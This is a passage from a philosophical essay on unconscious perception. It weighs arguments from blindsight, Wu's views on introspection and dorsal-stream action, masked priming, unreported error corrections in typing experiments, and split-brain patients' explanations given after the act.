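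Phillips thinks blindsight patients consciously see the things they discriminate. On his view, their vision is so poor, and so unlike ordinary sight, that they set a very cautious criterion for saying they see anything. If he is right, their reports should change when experimenters ask differently.

Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked the patient GY to press a button when he saw something, and he almost never pressed it for spots in his blind field. When they asked him instead to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same spots over large parts of that field. Weiskrantz found much the same with another patient, EY.

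The number of answer options also affects what patients report. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) studied a patient, GR, who reported no awareness when she could only answer yes or no. When she used a four-point scale from no experience to clear experience, her above-chance performance seemed to go with vague experiences. Mazzi and colleagues obtained a similar result with a patient called SL. Some of the trials she called guesses when she had two options corresponded to "weak experience" when she had four, and when she reported no experience she performed at chance.

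Phillips also offers an explanation for the patients' caution. In one experiment by Iona Alexander and Cowey, GY told red from blue with 92% accuracy, but when he opened his eyes only after the colour had appeared, he scored 48%, no better than guessing. He seems to have relied on the sudden change when the colour appeared. Phillips suggests that things in the blind field look different from their surroundings, but without any definite colour or shape. GY once compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background. Someone who sees normally on the other side might well hesitate to call this seeing. Phillips adds that GY had thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and that years of tedious experiments may have encouraged him to say "no".

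He considers his account simpler than the usual one because it requires only one conscious signal and a movable criterion, while the usual account adds an unconscious signal. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues more generally that psychologists should start by assuming that all perception is conscious.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients experience some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast, and concentrate on faint, still or slow-moving ones. Their main evidence is an experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli in his good field until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field.

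GY could also bet money on his answers. He bet high equally often on both sides, so he was not simply more cautious on his blind side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well there. He knew that he generally did well, but he was worse at telling which answers were correct.

Phillips replies that equal performance does not require equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means "stop" from the lamp's position, while someone who cannot see shapes can tell from its colour. GY might likewise have used different experiences on the two sides of his visual field and set a different criterion for each. Michel and Lau ask why, in that case, his reports of awareness also vary within the blind field without matching changes in performance. They consider it ad hoc to explain each such difference by proposing an unacknowledged experience.

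They also criticise the results from the four-point scale. SL performed at chance in four of five tasks but reported awareness on more than half of the trials, so her experiences were often unrelated to the feature she had to judge. Patients may notice from their own eye movements, for instance, that something is there without experiencing what it is. This could also explain why GY was more willing to say that he was "aware" than that he "saw".

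The deeper disagreement is about what the criterion is. Phillips treats it as a threshold for responding to a conscious signal. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, which a signal has to pass before it produces any experience. This could explain why we don't have faint experiences of elephants when neurons that code for elephants occasionally fire with no elephant present. Hits and false alarms cannot distinguish the two criteria, because raising either one produces more denials. Michel and Lau cite independent evidence that changes in perception can shift the measured criterion. For example, altering neural activity in the primary visual cortex of mice shifted it with little effect on sensitivity. Phillips accepts that independent grounds for a perceptual criterion would remove his objection that it is unparsimonious.

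In the invented case above, the yes-or-no answers predicted 76% correct in the two-interval test. GY's sensitivities in the two tests were related much as the theory predicts for moving stimuli, but for still ones he did better in the two-interval test than his yes-or-no answers predicted. A fixed, cautious criterion cannot explain this difference. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that GY's criterion shifted from trial to trial, which would make him seem less sensitive in the yes-or-no test than he was.

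Phillips accepts this explanation and suggests that GY has too little experience of using his blind field to keep his criterion steady. Michel and Lau ask why it should be unsteady only for still stimuli. They suggest that GY had no experience of those stimuli to anchor it. Phillips could answer that GY had more everyday practice with motion in his blind field, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that he did.

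Neither side can show from these data where the signal becomes conscious. Reports change with the instructions, so a flat "no" is weak evidence that the person experienced nothing, as Phillips says. But general caution can't fully explain the difference between 43% and 3% at equal performance.

### What faint experience could guide

Phillips limits his argument to cases where a patient voluntarily discriminates one thing from another. He leaves out fast adjustments to a movement already under way, if these depend on the parietal "automatic pilot" described by Pisella and colleagues. His hypothesis may therefore not cover the patient whose hand turned during the reach.

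Phillips considers TN's walk a striking example of spontaneous, voluntary behaviour. A faint experience of something standing out on the left would be enough to make a person bear right, so the walk, though impressive, is poor evidence that an unconscious state guided it.

The grasps Marcel reported are harder to explain this way. If things in the blind field only look different from their surroundings, the patient does not experience the size or shape that guides her hand. Michel and Lau object that an awareness that does not represent a feature cannot explain how the patient discriminates it, and the same applies to grasping. The dissociation argument requires only that the patient's experience lack the particular size or shape that guides her hand, and on Phillips's own description of blindsight it may well lack it.

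Phillips separately questions whether a state that affects behaviour belongs to the person at all. Zięba (2024), in *Unconscious Perception, Action, and the Problem of Attribution*, explains that this objection applies especially when people perform at chance, so it is weaker when they grasp accurately.

### Wu's argument about introspection

In *Is Vision for Action Unconscious?* (2020), published seven years after his defence of zombie action, Wu argued that even if the patient's criterion is reasonable and her denial is true, this would not show that the state guiding her hand is unconscious. He first points out that neuropsychologists test whether a patient's language, memory and attention still work after brain damage, but have no comparable test of whether she can still introspect reliably, though his main argument grants that she can.

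It starts from how people judge their own visual experience. Some philosophers think we turn a kind of inner attention on the experience. Gareth Evans thought we look at the world, judge how things are, and put "it seems to me that" in front of the result. Someone who looks for her keys on a cluttered table and judges that they are not there can also say that she doesn't see them. On both accounts, attention has to connect a visual state to a judgement. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

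1. A person's report about her visual experience is a conceptual response. She has to apply a concept, such as "vertical" or "light", to what she experiences.
2. According to the two-stream theory, the ventral stream supplies the visual information for conceptual responses.
3. So her report draws on ventral states.
4. According to the same theory, the dorsal states that guide movement do not supply information for such responses.
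5. A judgement is evidence about a state only if the person has some information about that state.
6. So her report that she does not see something is not evidence that the dorsal state guiding her hand is unconscious.

Wu's comparison is with someone who judges from another room whether her keys are on the dining table. Unless she has another source of information, she is guessing.

When DF says she cannot see the slot's orientation, Wu takes her to be right about an experience that depends on her damaged ventral stream. In blindsight, the ventral stream lacks its normal input from the primary visual cortex, while the dorsal stream probably receives signals by other routes. The patient correctly reports that one kind of visual experience is missing, but we cannot tell from the report whether the dorsal stream produces another kind.

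Wu applies this to his own earlier argument about the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which he assumed that people would notice if a disc looked two sizes at once. But if one of the two sizes belongs to a dorsal state, they cannot notice it by introspection.

Morgan Wallhagen had similarly argued against Clark in 2007 that a person may have an experience she does not report. This can look like special pleading, because one could say it of any denial. Wu's version is better motivated because it gives a reason to expect people not to report dorsal states in particular, and it takes that reason from the theory that defenders of zombie action usually rely on.

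The argument is also most open to attack at its fourth step. If Schenk and Milner are right that DF's dorsal stream helped her to name shapes she was about to grasp, dorsal information can sometimes reach a judgement. Wu accepts that the back part of the dorsal stream contributes to perceptual judgements, and he restricts his claim to processing tied to motor control, such as the pathway to the premotor cortex. But a defender of zombie action gains little from showing that the streams are connected. She would also have to show that the connection carries enough information for a person to notice a dorsal experience if she had one, and DF's improvement does not show that.

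### Guesses that reach the ventral stream

Wu's argument protects some cases of blindsight better than others, and Brogaard's article helps explain why. She divides vision into three kinds: unconscious vision for action, conscious vision for perception, and unconscious vision for perception. The last kind covers cases in which a patient uses visual information to answer a question but has no distinctly visual experience.

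Brogaard's example is another experiment by Marcel, who showed GY and TP a letter in the blind field and six letters in the good field. The patients had to pick out the matching letter and also the row whose letters had similar strokes. After some training, both did better than chance. She argues that the information must have reached working memory, and therefore the ventral stream, because the patients used it to make a report.

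If that is right, the fourth step of Wu's argument does not apply here, because the visual information did reach a conceptual response and the patients still had no distinctly visual experience to report. Phillips's objection does apply, since the patients made voluntary choices and may have had faint experiences that they did not count as seeing. Faint experiences seem to lack the detail that the quick grasps require, but there Wu can say that the patients' reports have no bearing on the dorsal state. Someone who wants to use blindsight as evidence of unconscious vision therefore needs to answer Phillips about the voluntary choices and Wu about the quick grasps.

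Brogaard accepts that complex visual behaviour may always require both streams, and that conscious vision can affect action. As an example, she describes an experiment in which Robert McIntosh and Gavin Lashley gave people wrong-sized replicas of two familiar matchboxes. The sizes people expected affected both how far they reached and how they opened their hand.

She nevertheless argues that we cannot gain cognitive access to the dorsal representations that guide action, and that these representations do not correlate with phenomenal consciousness. Wu agrees with something close to the first claim, but he would say that it undermines the usual evidence for the second. If people have no cognitive access to these representations, we cannot use their reports to determine whether the representations are conscious. The second claim then needs either support from something other than reports or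 a principle that connects consciousness with access.

### Does consciousness require access?

Wu considers an argument that uses such a principle:

1. If a dorsal state is phenomenally conscious, the person can introspect it.
2. If she can introspect it, it serves vision for perception.
3. Dorsal states that guide movement do not serve vision for perception.
4. So they are not phenomenally conscious.

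The first premise is an access condition, the claim that a state can be conscious only if the person has a certain kind of access to it. Many philosophers and scientists accept some such condition. They might ask in what sense an experience could be a person's own if she could never think about it, remember it or mention it.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett defended the condition with an imaginary "perfect experiment", in which surgeons leave an early visual area working but remove every connection through which the person could use its activity. On Block's view, she might still have an experience. Cohen and Dennett objected that nobody could ever have evidence for it, since she could never report it or act on it.

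Wu replies that their objection works equally well against the access condition. Testing whether access is necessary for consciousness would require removing access and showing that the experience had gone, but removing access also removes the means of checking. Critics of Block compare him to someone who thinks the refrigerator light stays on when the door is closed because it is on whenever she looks. But someone who claims that the light goes off can't check by opening the door either. We know how a refrigerator light works, but we don't have that knowledge about consciousness.

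Experiments on attention are of limited help in determining whether people experience what they do not report. People often fail to report a clearly visible object when they are attending to something else. This shows that they need attention to notice and report the object. To conclude that they did not experience it, we must already assume that they could have reported any experience they had.

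Wu's reply shows that the first premise goes beyond the experimental evidence, but not that it is false. Someone could still defend the access condition on the grounds that it makes better sense of everything else, which is why scientists regularly accept principles they cannot test in isolation. But she could no longer claim that blindsight or DF's grasping had by itself shown the condition to be true.

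### Guidance as a sufficient condition

Under the first premise above, consciousness would require conceptual access, which means the person can apply concepts to the content and use it in reasoning or report. Wu describes a broader kind, intentional access. A state is accessible in this sense if it is "poised for free use in intentional behavior", which includes reaching and grasping as well as reasoning and speech. An animal without concepts could have this kind of access.

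He thinks researchers have good practical reasons to prioritise conceptual access in humans, because people can report what they see. But it doesn't follow that consciousness depends on conceptual access. Assuming that it does would settle by definition whether vision that guides only movement can be conscious.

Wu then offers a principle for consideration, that if a visual state guides intentional action, it is conscious. The principle makes guidance sufficient for consciousness but not necessary, so someone lying still could have experiences that guide nothing. DF intends to post the card, and a visual state guides her hand, so that state would be conscious. The same would hold for Marcel's patients. The two streams would then support different parts of a person's awareness, and the person could talk about what one part presents and move accurately because of the other.

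A person might then have two conscious states that she cannot describe together, which seems to conflict with the idea that her experience is unified. Wu suggests that action could unify the two states. When someone reaches for a glass because she wants a drink, her ventral and dorsal states both serve the same intention, even if she can report only one of them.

He does not claim to have established any of this, only that it deserves serious consideration. There are at least three difficulties.

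Wu says experience-based control entails the principle, because he takes that view to cover all visually guided actions. But experience-based control is a claim about what typically happens, so the principle is much stronger.

It is also unclear how replacing conceptual access with intentional access supports the principle. If consciousness requires intentional rather than conceptual access, dorsal states are no longer ruled out because they can't be reported. But this shows only that they could be conscious, since intentional access is a necessary condition for consciousness, not a sufficient one.

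The third difficulty concerns "free use". DF can use a block's width for an immediate grasp but not for a report or a pretended grasp, and people in Pisella and colleagues' experiment sometimes followed a jumping dot against instructions. A state that works only for one kind of movement, for a moment, and sometimes against the person's wishes does not seem to be available for free use. It may guide part of an intentional action without being intentionally accessible in Wu's sense. Wu would have to drop "free" to include it, and the condition would then be very easy to meet.

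Wu considers what evidence could show that a dorsal state is unconscious. If neuroscientists knew in detail which brain activity goes with each kind of visual experience, they might find the activity for some visual state in a person who could not use that state for introspection or any other intentional action. They might then call the state unconscious, though Wu doubts whether it would belong to the person at all. But a state that cannot contribute to any intentional action could not be what guides DF's hand. On Wu's principle, then, no experiment could find an unconscious visual state guiding an intentional action, because the guidance itself would count as evidence that the state was conscious.

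## Unseen primes and typing errors: when an influence counts as the agent's own guidance

Phillips explains much of blindsight by supposing that patients see things faintly but are cautious about saying so. His explanation depends on their doing better than chance when they have to choose between answers. If a stimulus affected people's actions when they were at chance even in a forced choice, caution could not explain why they denied seeing it. Psychologists have looked for such effects mainly with a method called masked priming.

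### How masked priming works

The experimenter presents a stimulus, the prime, too briefly for people to see, or hides it by quickly showing another image, the mask, in or around the same place. People then respond to a visible target, which may be the mask itself, for example by naming its colour. If they respond faster or more accurately when the prime matches the target than when it doesn't, the prime has had an effect. A separate test measures how well they can detect the prime. If they do no better than chance (d' = 0), psychologists say the prime is below the objective threshold.

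Phillips (2018), in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, warns that many well-known studies never showed that people were at chance, but he accepts the prevailing view that primes can have effects even when people are. He singles out Snodgrass, Shevrin and colleagues for their care in testing for chance performance. They flashed one of four words, such as "pain" or "rose", for one millisecond, and people could not detect that anything had appeared. People then had to say which word it was, and overall they were right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

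But the experimenters had asked them sometimes to look carefully for any part of the word they could make out, and sometimes to say the first word that came to mind. People who preferred looking were right about 28% of the time when they looked, and only 22 to 23% when they said the first word. Both differences from 25% were small but statistically significant, so the word must have affected the answers in some way.

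Cressman and colleagues (2013) used arrows in a pointing task. Participants began to point at the middle of three squares. A prime then appeared, followed by a mask that hid it. On 70% of trials the mask was neutral, and participants carried on to the middle square. On the other 30% the mask was a visible arrow, and they had to redirect their hand quickly in the direction it showed. The arrow pointed one way on 80% of these trials, and participants knew which way.

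Participants responded faster to the arrow they expected. They also responded faster when the hidden prime had pointed the same way as the visible arrow than when it had pointed the other way or been neutral. But the prime had the same effect whether or not the visible arrow was the one they expected. Phillips grants for the sake of argument that nobody saw the primes.

In these experiments the prime might have worked through some crude sensory signal, with nothing in the brain representing an object or its properties. Norman and colleagues (2014) ruled this out for colour. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lamp, and the visual system normally corrects for the lamp, which is why a white page looks white at dusk. The experimenters showed a coloured disc, changed the lighting, and then showed a ring that masked the disc. One ring reflected the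 same light to the eye as the disc had, while another had the same surface colour. People named the ring's colour slightly faster when it matched the disc in surface colour, although they could not detect the disc. Their visual systems had apparently worked out the colour of a disc they did not see. (The test of awareness asked how confident people were that a disc had appeared, not what colour it was.)

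### The problem of attribution

Both sides often use the philosopher Tyler Burge's definition of perception, which Phillips and Block (2016) adopt as common ground in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. On this definition, a perceptual state has to represent the world objectively, for example by representing a surface as the same colour under different lamps, and it has to belong to the individual and not merely to some part of her. Norman and colleagues' result matters because the hidden disc seems to produce a state that meets the first condition. Phillips denies that anyone has shown that the state belongs to the individual, and he calls this the problem of attribution.

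He compares the prime to a stimulus that makes a person's pupils widen without her seeing it. Wider pupils may help her see the next thing more easily and respond to it faster, but nobody would conclude that she had perceived the stimulus that widened them. The disc may work similarly, by activating representations of a colour in her visual system so that it processes a ring of that colour more quickly and she names the ring sooner. This could happen without the representation of the disc being available to her for anything.

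Phillips therefore needs a way to tell which states belong to the person. If only conscious states belonged to her, unconscious perception would be impossible by definition. Gareth Evans required that the information feed into a system that thinks and applies concepts, which would probably exclude every stimulus below the objective threshold. A purely causal condition would include too much. Everything a person does depends on processes in parts of her, so all of those processes would count as hers.

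Phillips turns instead to Burge's idea that a state typically belongs to the individual if it is available to "central coordinating agency". The phrase is a placeholder for whatever systems let a person act, as opposed to having things happen inside her. Phillips connects it with Harry Frankfurt's remark that a person's pupils dilate but she does not dilate them, because some mechanism in her, rather than she herself, guides the change. In a later article he says that the key criterion, at least as evidence, is whether the representation is available for guiding intentional action. He thinks availability gives us our basic understanding of what makes a state a person's own, and that without it we need some other reason to attribute the state to her, though he does not claim that such a state could never be hers.

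The one-millisecond words fail this standard. Someone who says the first word that comes to mind is still trying to name the right one, and the hidden word makes her less likely to succeed. When she looks carefully, the word helps her, but Phillips considers this a coincidence because she has no control over whether it helps or hinders her. Snodgrass and Shevrin themselves call such effects "radically uncontrollable". Phillips says the same of Cressman and colleagues' arrows, which affected participants' hand movements regardless of what they knew and intended.

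The arrows support him less well than the words do. Cressman and colleagues varied what people expected but not what they intended, which was always to follow the visible arrow. The prime presumably moved the hand only because participants had prepared to respond to arrows, so its effect depended on their intention in at least one way. But they could not discount the prime. When it pointed the wrong way, it delayed them even though they were trying to respond only to the visible arrow.

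Phillips combines the problem of attribution with the problem of the criterion into a dilemma. If people can discriminate a stimulus better than chance, they may have seen it consciously but set a strict standard for saying so. If they cannot, its effects give no reason to say that they perceived it. He suggests that whatever makes a perceptual state the person's own may also be enough to make it conscious.

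He adds that discriminating better than chance is plausibly a basic requirement for attributing a state to someone. If so, no experiment below the objective threshold could reveal unconscious perception, and the fact that none has is no evidence against it.

### Automatic movements and intentions

Phillips also applies the problem of attribution to DF. He thinks the fine adjustment of her grip probably does not count as her guidance, and he points to terms scientists use for the dorsal stream, such as "automatic pilot" and "semiautonomous robot". On this view, she chooses to pick up the block, but a subsystem sets how far apart her fingers are.

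Shepherd and Mylopoulos (2021), in *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, argue that a response can be automatic and still be the agent's own. Skilled people deliberately train quick, reflex-like responses so that they can use them. Shepherd and Mylopoulos also borrow Wu's idea that one action can be automatic in some respects and controlled in others. When someone reaches for a target, her intention makes the movement a reach for that target, but it may not determine her arm's speed or exact path.

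They propose that a representation is available to a person's central coordinating agency if she can exploit it for guidance. She can exploit it in a given situation if

- it can occur in that situation, and
- it tends to contribute to her control of what she is doing, partly because it is coherently sensitive to the other states involved in that control, such as her intentions, or because they are coherently sensitive to it.

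They offer this as a sufficient condition for a state to be the person's own. It does not require her to be able to report the state, or to think about it.

To show that dorsal states can meet the condition, Shepherd and Mylopoulos reinterpret Pisella and colleagues' experiment, in which some people followed a jumping dot although they had been told to stop. Corrections were much more common when the instruction was to follow the dot (30%) than when it was to stop (9%), and Shepherd and Mylopoulos see no good explanation for this difference if intentions don't affect the corrections. They suggest that most participants reached cautiously and waited until they had seen clearly whether the dot jumped, while a few reached quickly and planned to update the movement if necessary. On this reading, the quick reachers followed the dot in line with their original intention, which they failed to change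 in time.

This reading has two weaknesses. Shepherd and Mylopoulos treat the 9% as a proportion of people, but it was a proportion of trials, and each group had only six members. They would have to say that the same person reached cautiously on some trials and quickly on others. There is also a simpler explanation for the difference between the groups, which is that the correction is automatic but people can suppress it or add to it after about 240 milliseconds. This would explain why the instruction made a difference only in the slower movements.

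A later experiment by Cameron and colleagues (2009) gives them better evidence. When people had to ignore the jump and continue to the dot's original place, their hands deviated in only 7% of cases, compared with 36% when they had to stop at the jump. An intention formed before the reach begins can apparently prevent most of the corrections, although a decision to stop comes too late for many of them. The corrections thus depend on what the person set out to do, unlike the widening of her pupils.

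### Errors people correct without noticing

Shepherd and Mylopoulos also draw evidence from how people respond to their own mistakes. After an error, people tend to act more slowly, attend more closely to what just happened, and briefly hold back other movements. Scalp recordings also show an early electrical signal, the error-related negativity. These changes occur together across many kinds of task and generally help a person recover from the error. Shepherd and Mylopoulos therefore argue that the state that registers the error contributes coherently to her control, and so belongs to her. If an error can have these effects without her being aware of it, that state is a candidate for unconscious perception.

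In an eye-movement study by Endrass and colleagues (2007), a circle appeared for 100 milliseconds in one of two squares, and participants had to look at the matching place in the other square. They often looked towards the circle first by mistake. When asked 900 milliseconds later whether they had performed correctly, they failed to report about 60% of their errors. They corrected 89% of the unreported errors but only 33% of the reported ones, and they corrected the unreported ones 112 milliseconds sooner on average. The early electrical signal followed both reported and unreported errors.

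A participant whose eyes start the wrong way and turn back at once might reasonably say that she performed correctly, even if she noticed the slip. Ficarella and colleagues (2019) avoided this difficulty by asking about slips directly. Their participants pressed buttons while sensors recorded their muscle activity, including when they only began to press the wrong button. They then said whether they had begun to make such an error and how sure they were. They confidently reported about 35% of these partial errors and confidently denied about half, although they had corrected the ones they denied.

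That is good evidence that people can correct an error without knowing about it, but it is less clear that they perceived the error unconsciously. In Shepherd's control loop, the predicted result of a command can start a correction before any feedback arrives from the senses. A person could then correct the error without perceiving, consciously or unconsciously, her finger or eye moving the wrong way. Shepherd and Mylopoulos say that registering an error requires sensory feedback, but the model does not support this for every error.

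### The typists and the dishonest screen

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump of Vanderbilt University sometimes made what typists saw on a screen differ from what they had typed. Science News' *The fingers don’t lie* reports that they recruited people who typed more than 40 words a minute with all their fingers and could copy a paragraph with over 90% accuracy. The typists then typed single words, which appeared on the screen. In about 6% of the words, the computer inserted a common typing error, turning "sweat" into "swaet" or "swet". It also silently corrected about 45% of the typists' real errors.

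The typists slowed down after their real errors, even when the screen showed the word correctly typed, but not after errors the computer had inserted. Their later reports depended much more on the screen. According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, the vast majority took credit for the computer's corrections and accepted its errors as their own. When Logan and Crump asked them directly whether they had noticed the computer correcting their mistakes, about 20% still had not noticed anything unusual.

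People who trust a computer have no reason to question what it shows them, so these answers reveal little about what the typists felt as they typed. In a third experiment, Logan and Crump therefore told the typists in advance that the screen would sometimes hide errors and sometimes add them. Each typist typed 600 words, about 92% of them correctly, and said after each word which of four things had happened. Logan and Crump measured slowing from the time between keystrokes on the word before an error and on the two words after it.

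| What the typist did | What the screen showed | Slower afterwards? | How well typists could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed correctly | Correct word | No | Could not tell it from a hidden error |
| Made an error | Error | Yes | Told it from an inserted error better than chance |
| Typed correctly | Inserted error | No | Told it from a real error better than chance |
| Made an error | Correct word | Yes | Could not tell it from correct typing |

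Shepherd and Mylopoulos focus on the hidden errors. The typists' reports did not distinguish these errors from correct words, yet their fingers slowed after the errors and not after correct words. Shepherd and Mylopoulos take this to show that the typists had an unconscious haptic representation of their finger movements, based on touch and the felt position of the hand. If they are right, neither side of Phillips's dilemma applies to the typists. Caution does not explain their answers, because they told the two kinds of trial apart no better than chance, and the slowing is part of a useful response to error rather than a stray effect.

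*Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* cites later work by Snyder and colleagues that also found that typists slow down only after real errors. So the finding seems secure, but there are several ways to resist what Shepherd and Mylopoulos infer from it.

A typist who sees the right word on the screen may have felt a slip and decided that she was wrong about it. Her report would then show which source she trusted, not that she had felt nothing. The inserted errors support this possibility, because the typists could sometimes tell that their fingers had been right when the screen showed a mistake, so some information about their fingers reached their reports. Shepherd and Mylopoulos also concede that typists identified hidden errors more often than they would have if they had simply believed the screen. They suggest that the typists may have had a vague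 feeling that the word had not gone smoothly, without any experience of the error itself. In support they cite a study by Charles and colleagues (2013), who showed people a digit for 16 to 100 milliseconds before masking it and asked whether it was greater or less than 5. Even when people said they had not seen the digit, they could tell better than chance whether their answer had been right. But these people also decided for themselves what counted as "seen", so the problem of the criterion applies to this study too.

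It is also not obvious that slowing down is guidance. A typist can slow down after a mistake if she has only a signal that something went wrong, without representing which finger moved or which key it should have struck. Endrass and colleagues found slowing only after the errors that people reported, and Shepherd and Mylopoulos admit that they cannot yet explain why typing should be different.

A typist who deletes a wrong letter and replaces it is doing something much closer to guidance. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected 14,841 errors from people who had 1.8 seconds to type each seven- or eight-letter word they heard. After each word, people said whether they had made an error, and the instructions stressed that a corrected error still counted. In one study, people denied making an error in 19.2% of the words in which they had pressed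 the backspace key. In another, they did so in 10.3%. People in that study typed out "yes" or "no", so that a slip on a single key could not change their answer. The experimenters also followed these denials by asking whether the person had tried to correct anything, and people still said no in 241 of 394 cases.

Pinet and Nozari reject the obvious explanation, forgetting, because people usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, whereas unreported corrections were, if anything, more common there. That makes one kind of forgetting unlikely, but people might forget a routine keystroke for reasons unrelated to its place in the word. They also made the opposite mistake, saying on 825 trials that they had tried to correct an error when they had never touched the backspace key. Their reports were therefore unreliable in both directions, and some of the missing reports may just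 be careless answers. Still, the unreported corrections are better evidence than the slowing, because the typist stopped, went back, and resumed from the right letter. Typists could see the screen as they typed, so the state that guided the correction may even have been visual.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Zięba thinks Phillips's argument fails whatever the typing experiments show. As he reconstructs it, a conscious intention, decision or plan to behave in a certain way is good evidence that the behaviour is the person's own action. Unseen stimuli produce their effects without any such intention. The best explanation is that the states behind these effects are not available to central coordinating agency, so there is no reason to treat those states as the person's perceptions.

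Zięba objects that Phillips treats a sufficient condition for guidance as if it were necessary. A state might guide an action even if the person has no conscious intention to respond to it. Phillips told Zięba in conversation that his argument does not rely on the condition being necessary. Zięba replies that, in that case, a state that fails the condition may still guide the action. He suggests a weaker condition, that a state helps guide an action if its content helps make sense of why or how the person acted. As a possible example, he cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which hidden pictures of nudes drew people's attention. Sebastian Watzl says that such effects vary with a person's goals, as one would expect if the whole person were responding.

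Phillips could respond by making conscious intention necessary after all. Zięba argues that this would contradict something else he believes:

1. Phillips distinguishes perception by the person from mere processing in her visual system. Perception in the ordinary sense is something we recognise from what it is like and from how people ordinarily talk about it.
2. If that distinction holds for perception, consistency requires it for action too. So we should recognise a person's actions by ordinary standards, not by what some system in her brain is doing.
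3. By those standards, people do many things without consciously intending them. Someone may hum, fidget or tap her foot and find out only later that she has been doing it. These are still things she does, whereas lurching forward when a bus brakes is something that happens to her.
4. So conscious intention is not necessary for action.

Phillips might say that the person who taps her foot has an unconscious intention. Zięba asks why an unconscious perception can't also be hers if an unconscious intention can.

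Tim Bayne argues that volition is essentially conscious, which would give Phillips a reason to reject unconscious intentions. But Phillips would still have to deny that foot-tapping is an action, or claim that everyone who does it has a fleeting conscious intention that they cannot recall. Both claims are hard to believe.

Phillips has a better reply, because Zięba's reconstruction does not quite fit what Phillips wrote. Participants in Cressman and colleagues' experiment did consciously intend to point, but Phillips objected that they could not use the prime to carry out that intention, or stop it from interfering. He could therefore drop the demand for a conscious intention and ask whether the influence responds to what the person is trying to do. Foot-tapping passes this test because, as Zięba says himself, a person can stop at any moment, and she can usually speed up or keep time with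 a tune if she wants to. The one-millisecond words fail it, because they lowered people's scores when they were trying to get the answer right. This test also uses only ordinary ideas about what someone wants and can do, so it does not conflict with the distinction between the person and her parts.

The reply also answers Zięba's complaint about sufficient conditions, because Phillips would have more to argue from than the absence of one sign of guidance. If an effect persists when it works against a person's aims, that is positive evidence that she is not guiding it. It is not proof, since people sometimes lose control of things they are doing.

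But if Phillips takes this way out, he can no longer dismiss DF's grip so easily. Her hand turns because she is posting a card, and her fingers open to fit a block because she wants to pick it up. The visual state behind these movements serves her aims in a way that the hidden words do not. Phillips foresees this and asks why we should not also suppose that the state is conscious if the guidance is hers. DF had to choose between two answers, so caution cannot explain why she was at chance when she only looked at Schenk and Milner's shapes. But she usually named the shapes correctly when she was about to grasp them. Phillips can therefore say that she was above the objective threshold while preparing her grasp, and that any argument from her failure to report the width must rely on answers she gave at a different time.

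## Split-brain patients and explanations given after the act

What DF could report depended on what she was about to do, while in split-brain patients it can seem to depend on which part of the body answers. The patient's left hand points to the correct picture, but he says he saw something else or nothing. Some patients also give sincere but wrong explanations of what the hand did.

### Showing a picture to one hemisphere

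The corpus callosum is a bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons cut it, partly or completely, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading when nothing else has worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025), surgeons performed most of these operations in the 1960s, and patients show little effect in everyday life.

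Experimenters can send a word to one hemisphere alone because each hemisphere receives visual signals mainly from the opposite side of the visual field. Each also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere produces speech. If a patient stares at a dot and a word flashes to the left of it, the signals go to the right hemisphere and cannot cross the cut to the left hemisphere. The flash has to be brief, or the patient will look at the word and both hemispheres will receive it. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, used flashes of 100 to 150 milliseconds, which end before the eyes have time to move.

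Suppose "TAXABLE" appears with "TAX" to the left of the dot and "ABLE" to the right. A typical patient says that the word was "ABLE", but if the experimenter asks him to write it with his left hand, he writes "TAX".

### The claw, the snow and the shovel

The best-known trial involved P.S., a boy whose surgeons had cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described it in their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*. They flashed two pictures at once, a chicken's claw on the right and a snow scene on the left. P.S. then had several pictures in front of him and had to choose the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

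Both were good choices. The experimenters asked him about them, and an undated teaching page, *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, gives his reply as "I saw a claw and I picked the chicken". He added that you have to clean out the chicken shed with a shovel.

P.S. did not mention snow, and in other tests LeDoux and colleagues confirmed that he could not name words flashed on the left. He stated the chicken shed explanation as fact, not as a guess. But the shed presumably played no part in the choice, because the hemisphere that mainly controls the left hand had received the snow scene, and the shovel matched that scene.

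On a single trial this could be a coincidence, since a shovel suits a chicken shed. Other cases make that less likely. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. His comments showed that he had no idea why. Gazzaniga later called the process that produces explanations like P.S.'s "the interpreter", and located it in the left hemisphere.

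### Two failures of report

In his answer, P.S. left out the picture that had guided his left hand, and he gave a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. People can make either mistake without the other. DF cannot report the width of a block, but she does not invent a reason for the way her fingers opened. Someone else could describe the snow scene accurately and still be wrong about why she picked the shovel.

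Only what the patient leaves out of the explanation bears on whether the state that guided the action was conscious. The false reason the patient gives concerns how well people know the causes of what they do.

Even P.S.'s omission differs from DF's. DF grasps a block to pick it up, but P.S. pointed to a picture to show what went with what he had seen. His pointing was therefore a report, so the trial shows a conflict between two reports rather than between a report and an action. The dissociation argument treats a person's failure to report something as evidence that she did not experience it. Applying it here would require a reason to believe what P.S. said over what he reported with his left hand.

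LeDoux and colleagues let P.S. answer much more freely, by spelling words with Scrabble letters, which he did mostly with his left hand. They asked him questions aloud with the key words missing and flashed those words on the left. When asked "Who are you?", he spelled "Paul". He also spelled his girlfriend's name and the correct day for tomorrow. When asked what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", though he often said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

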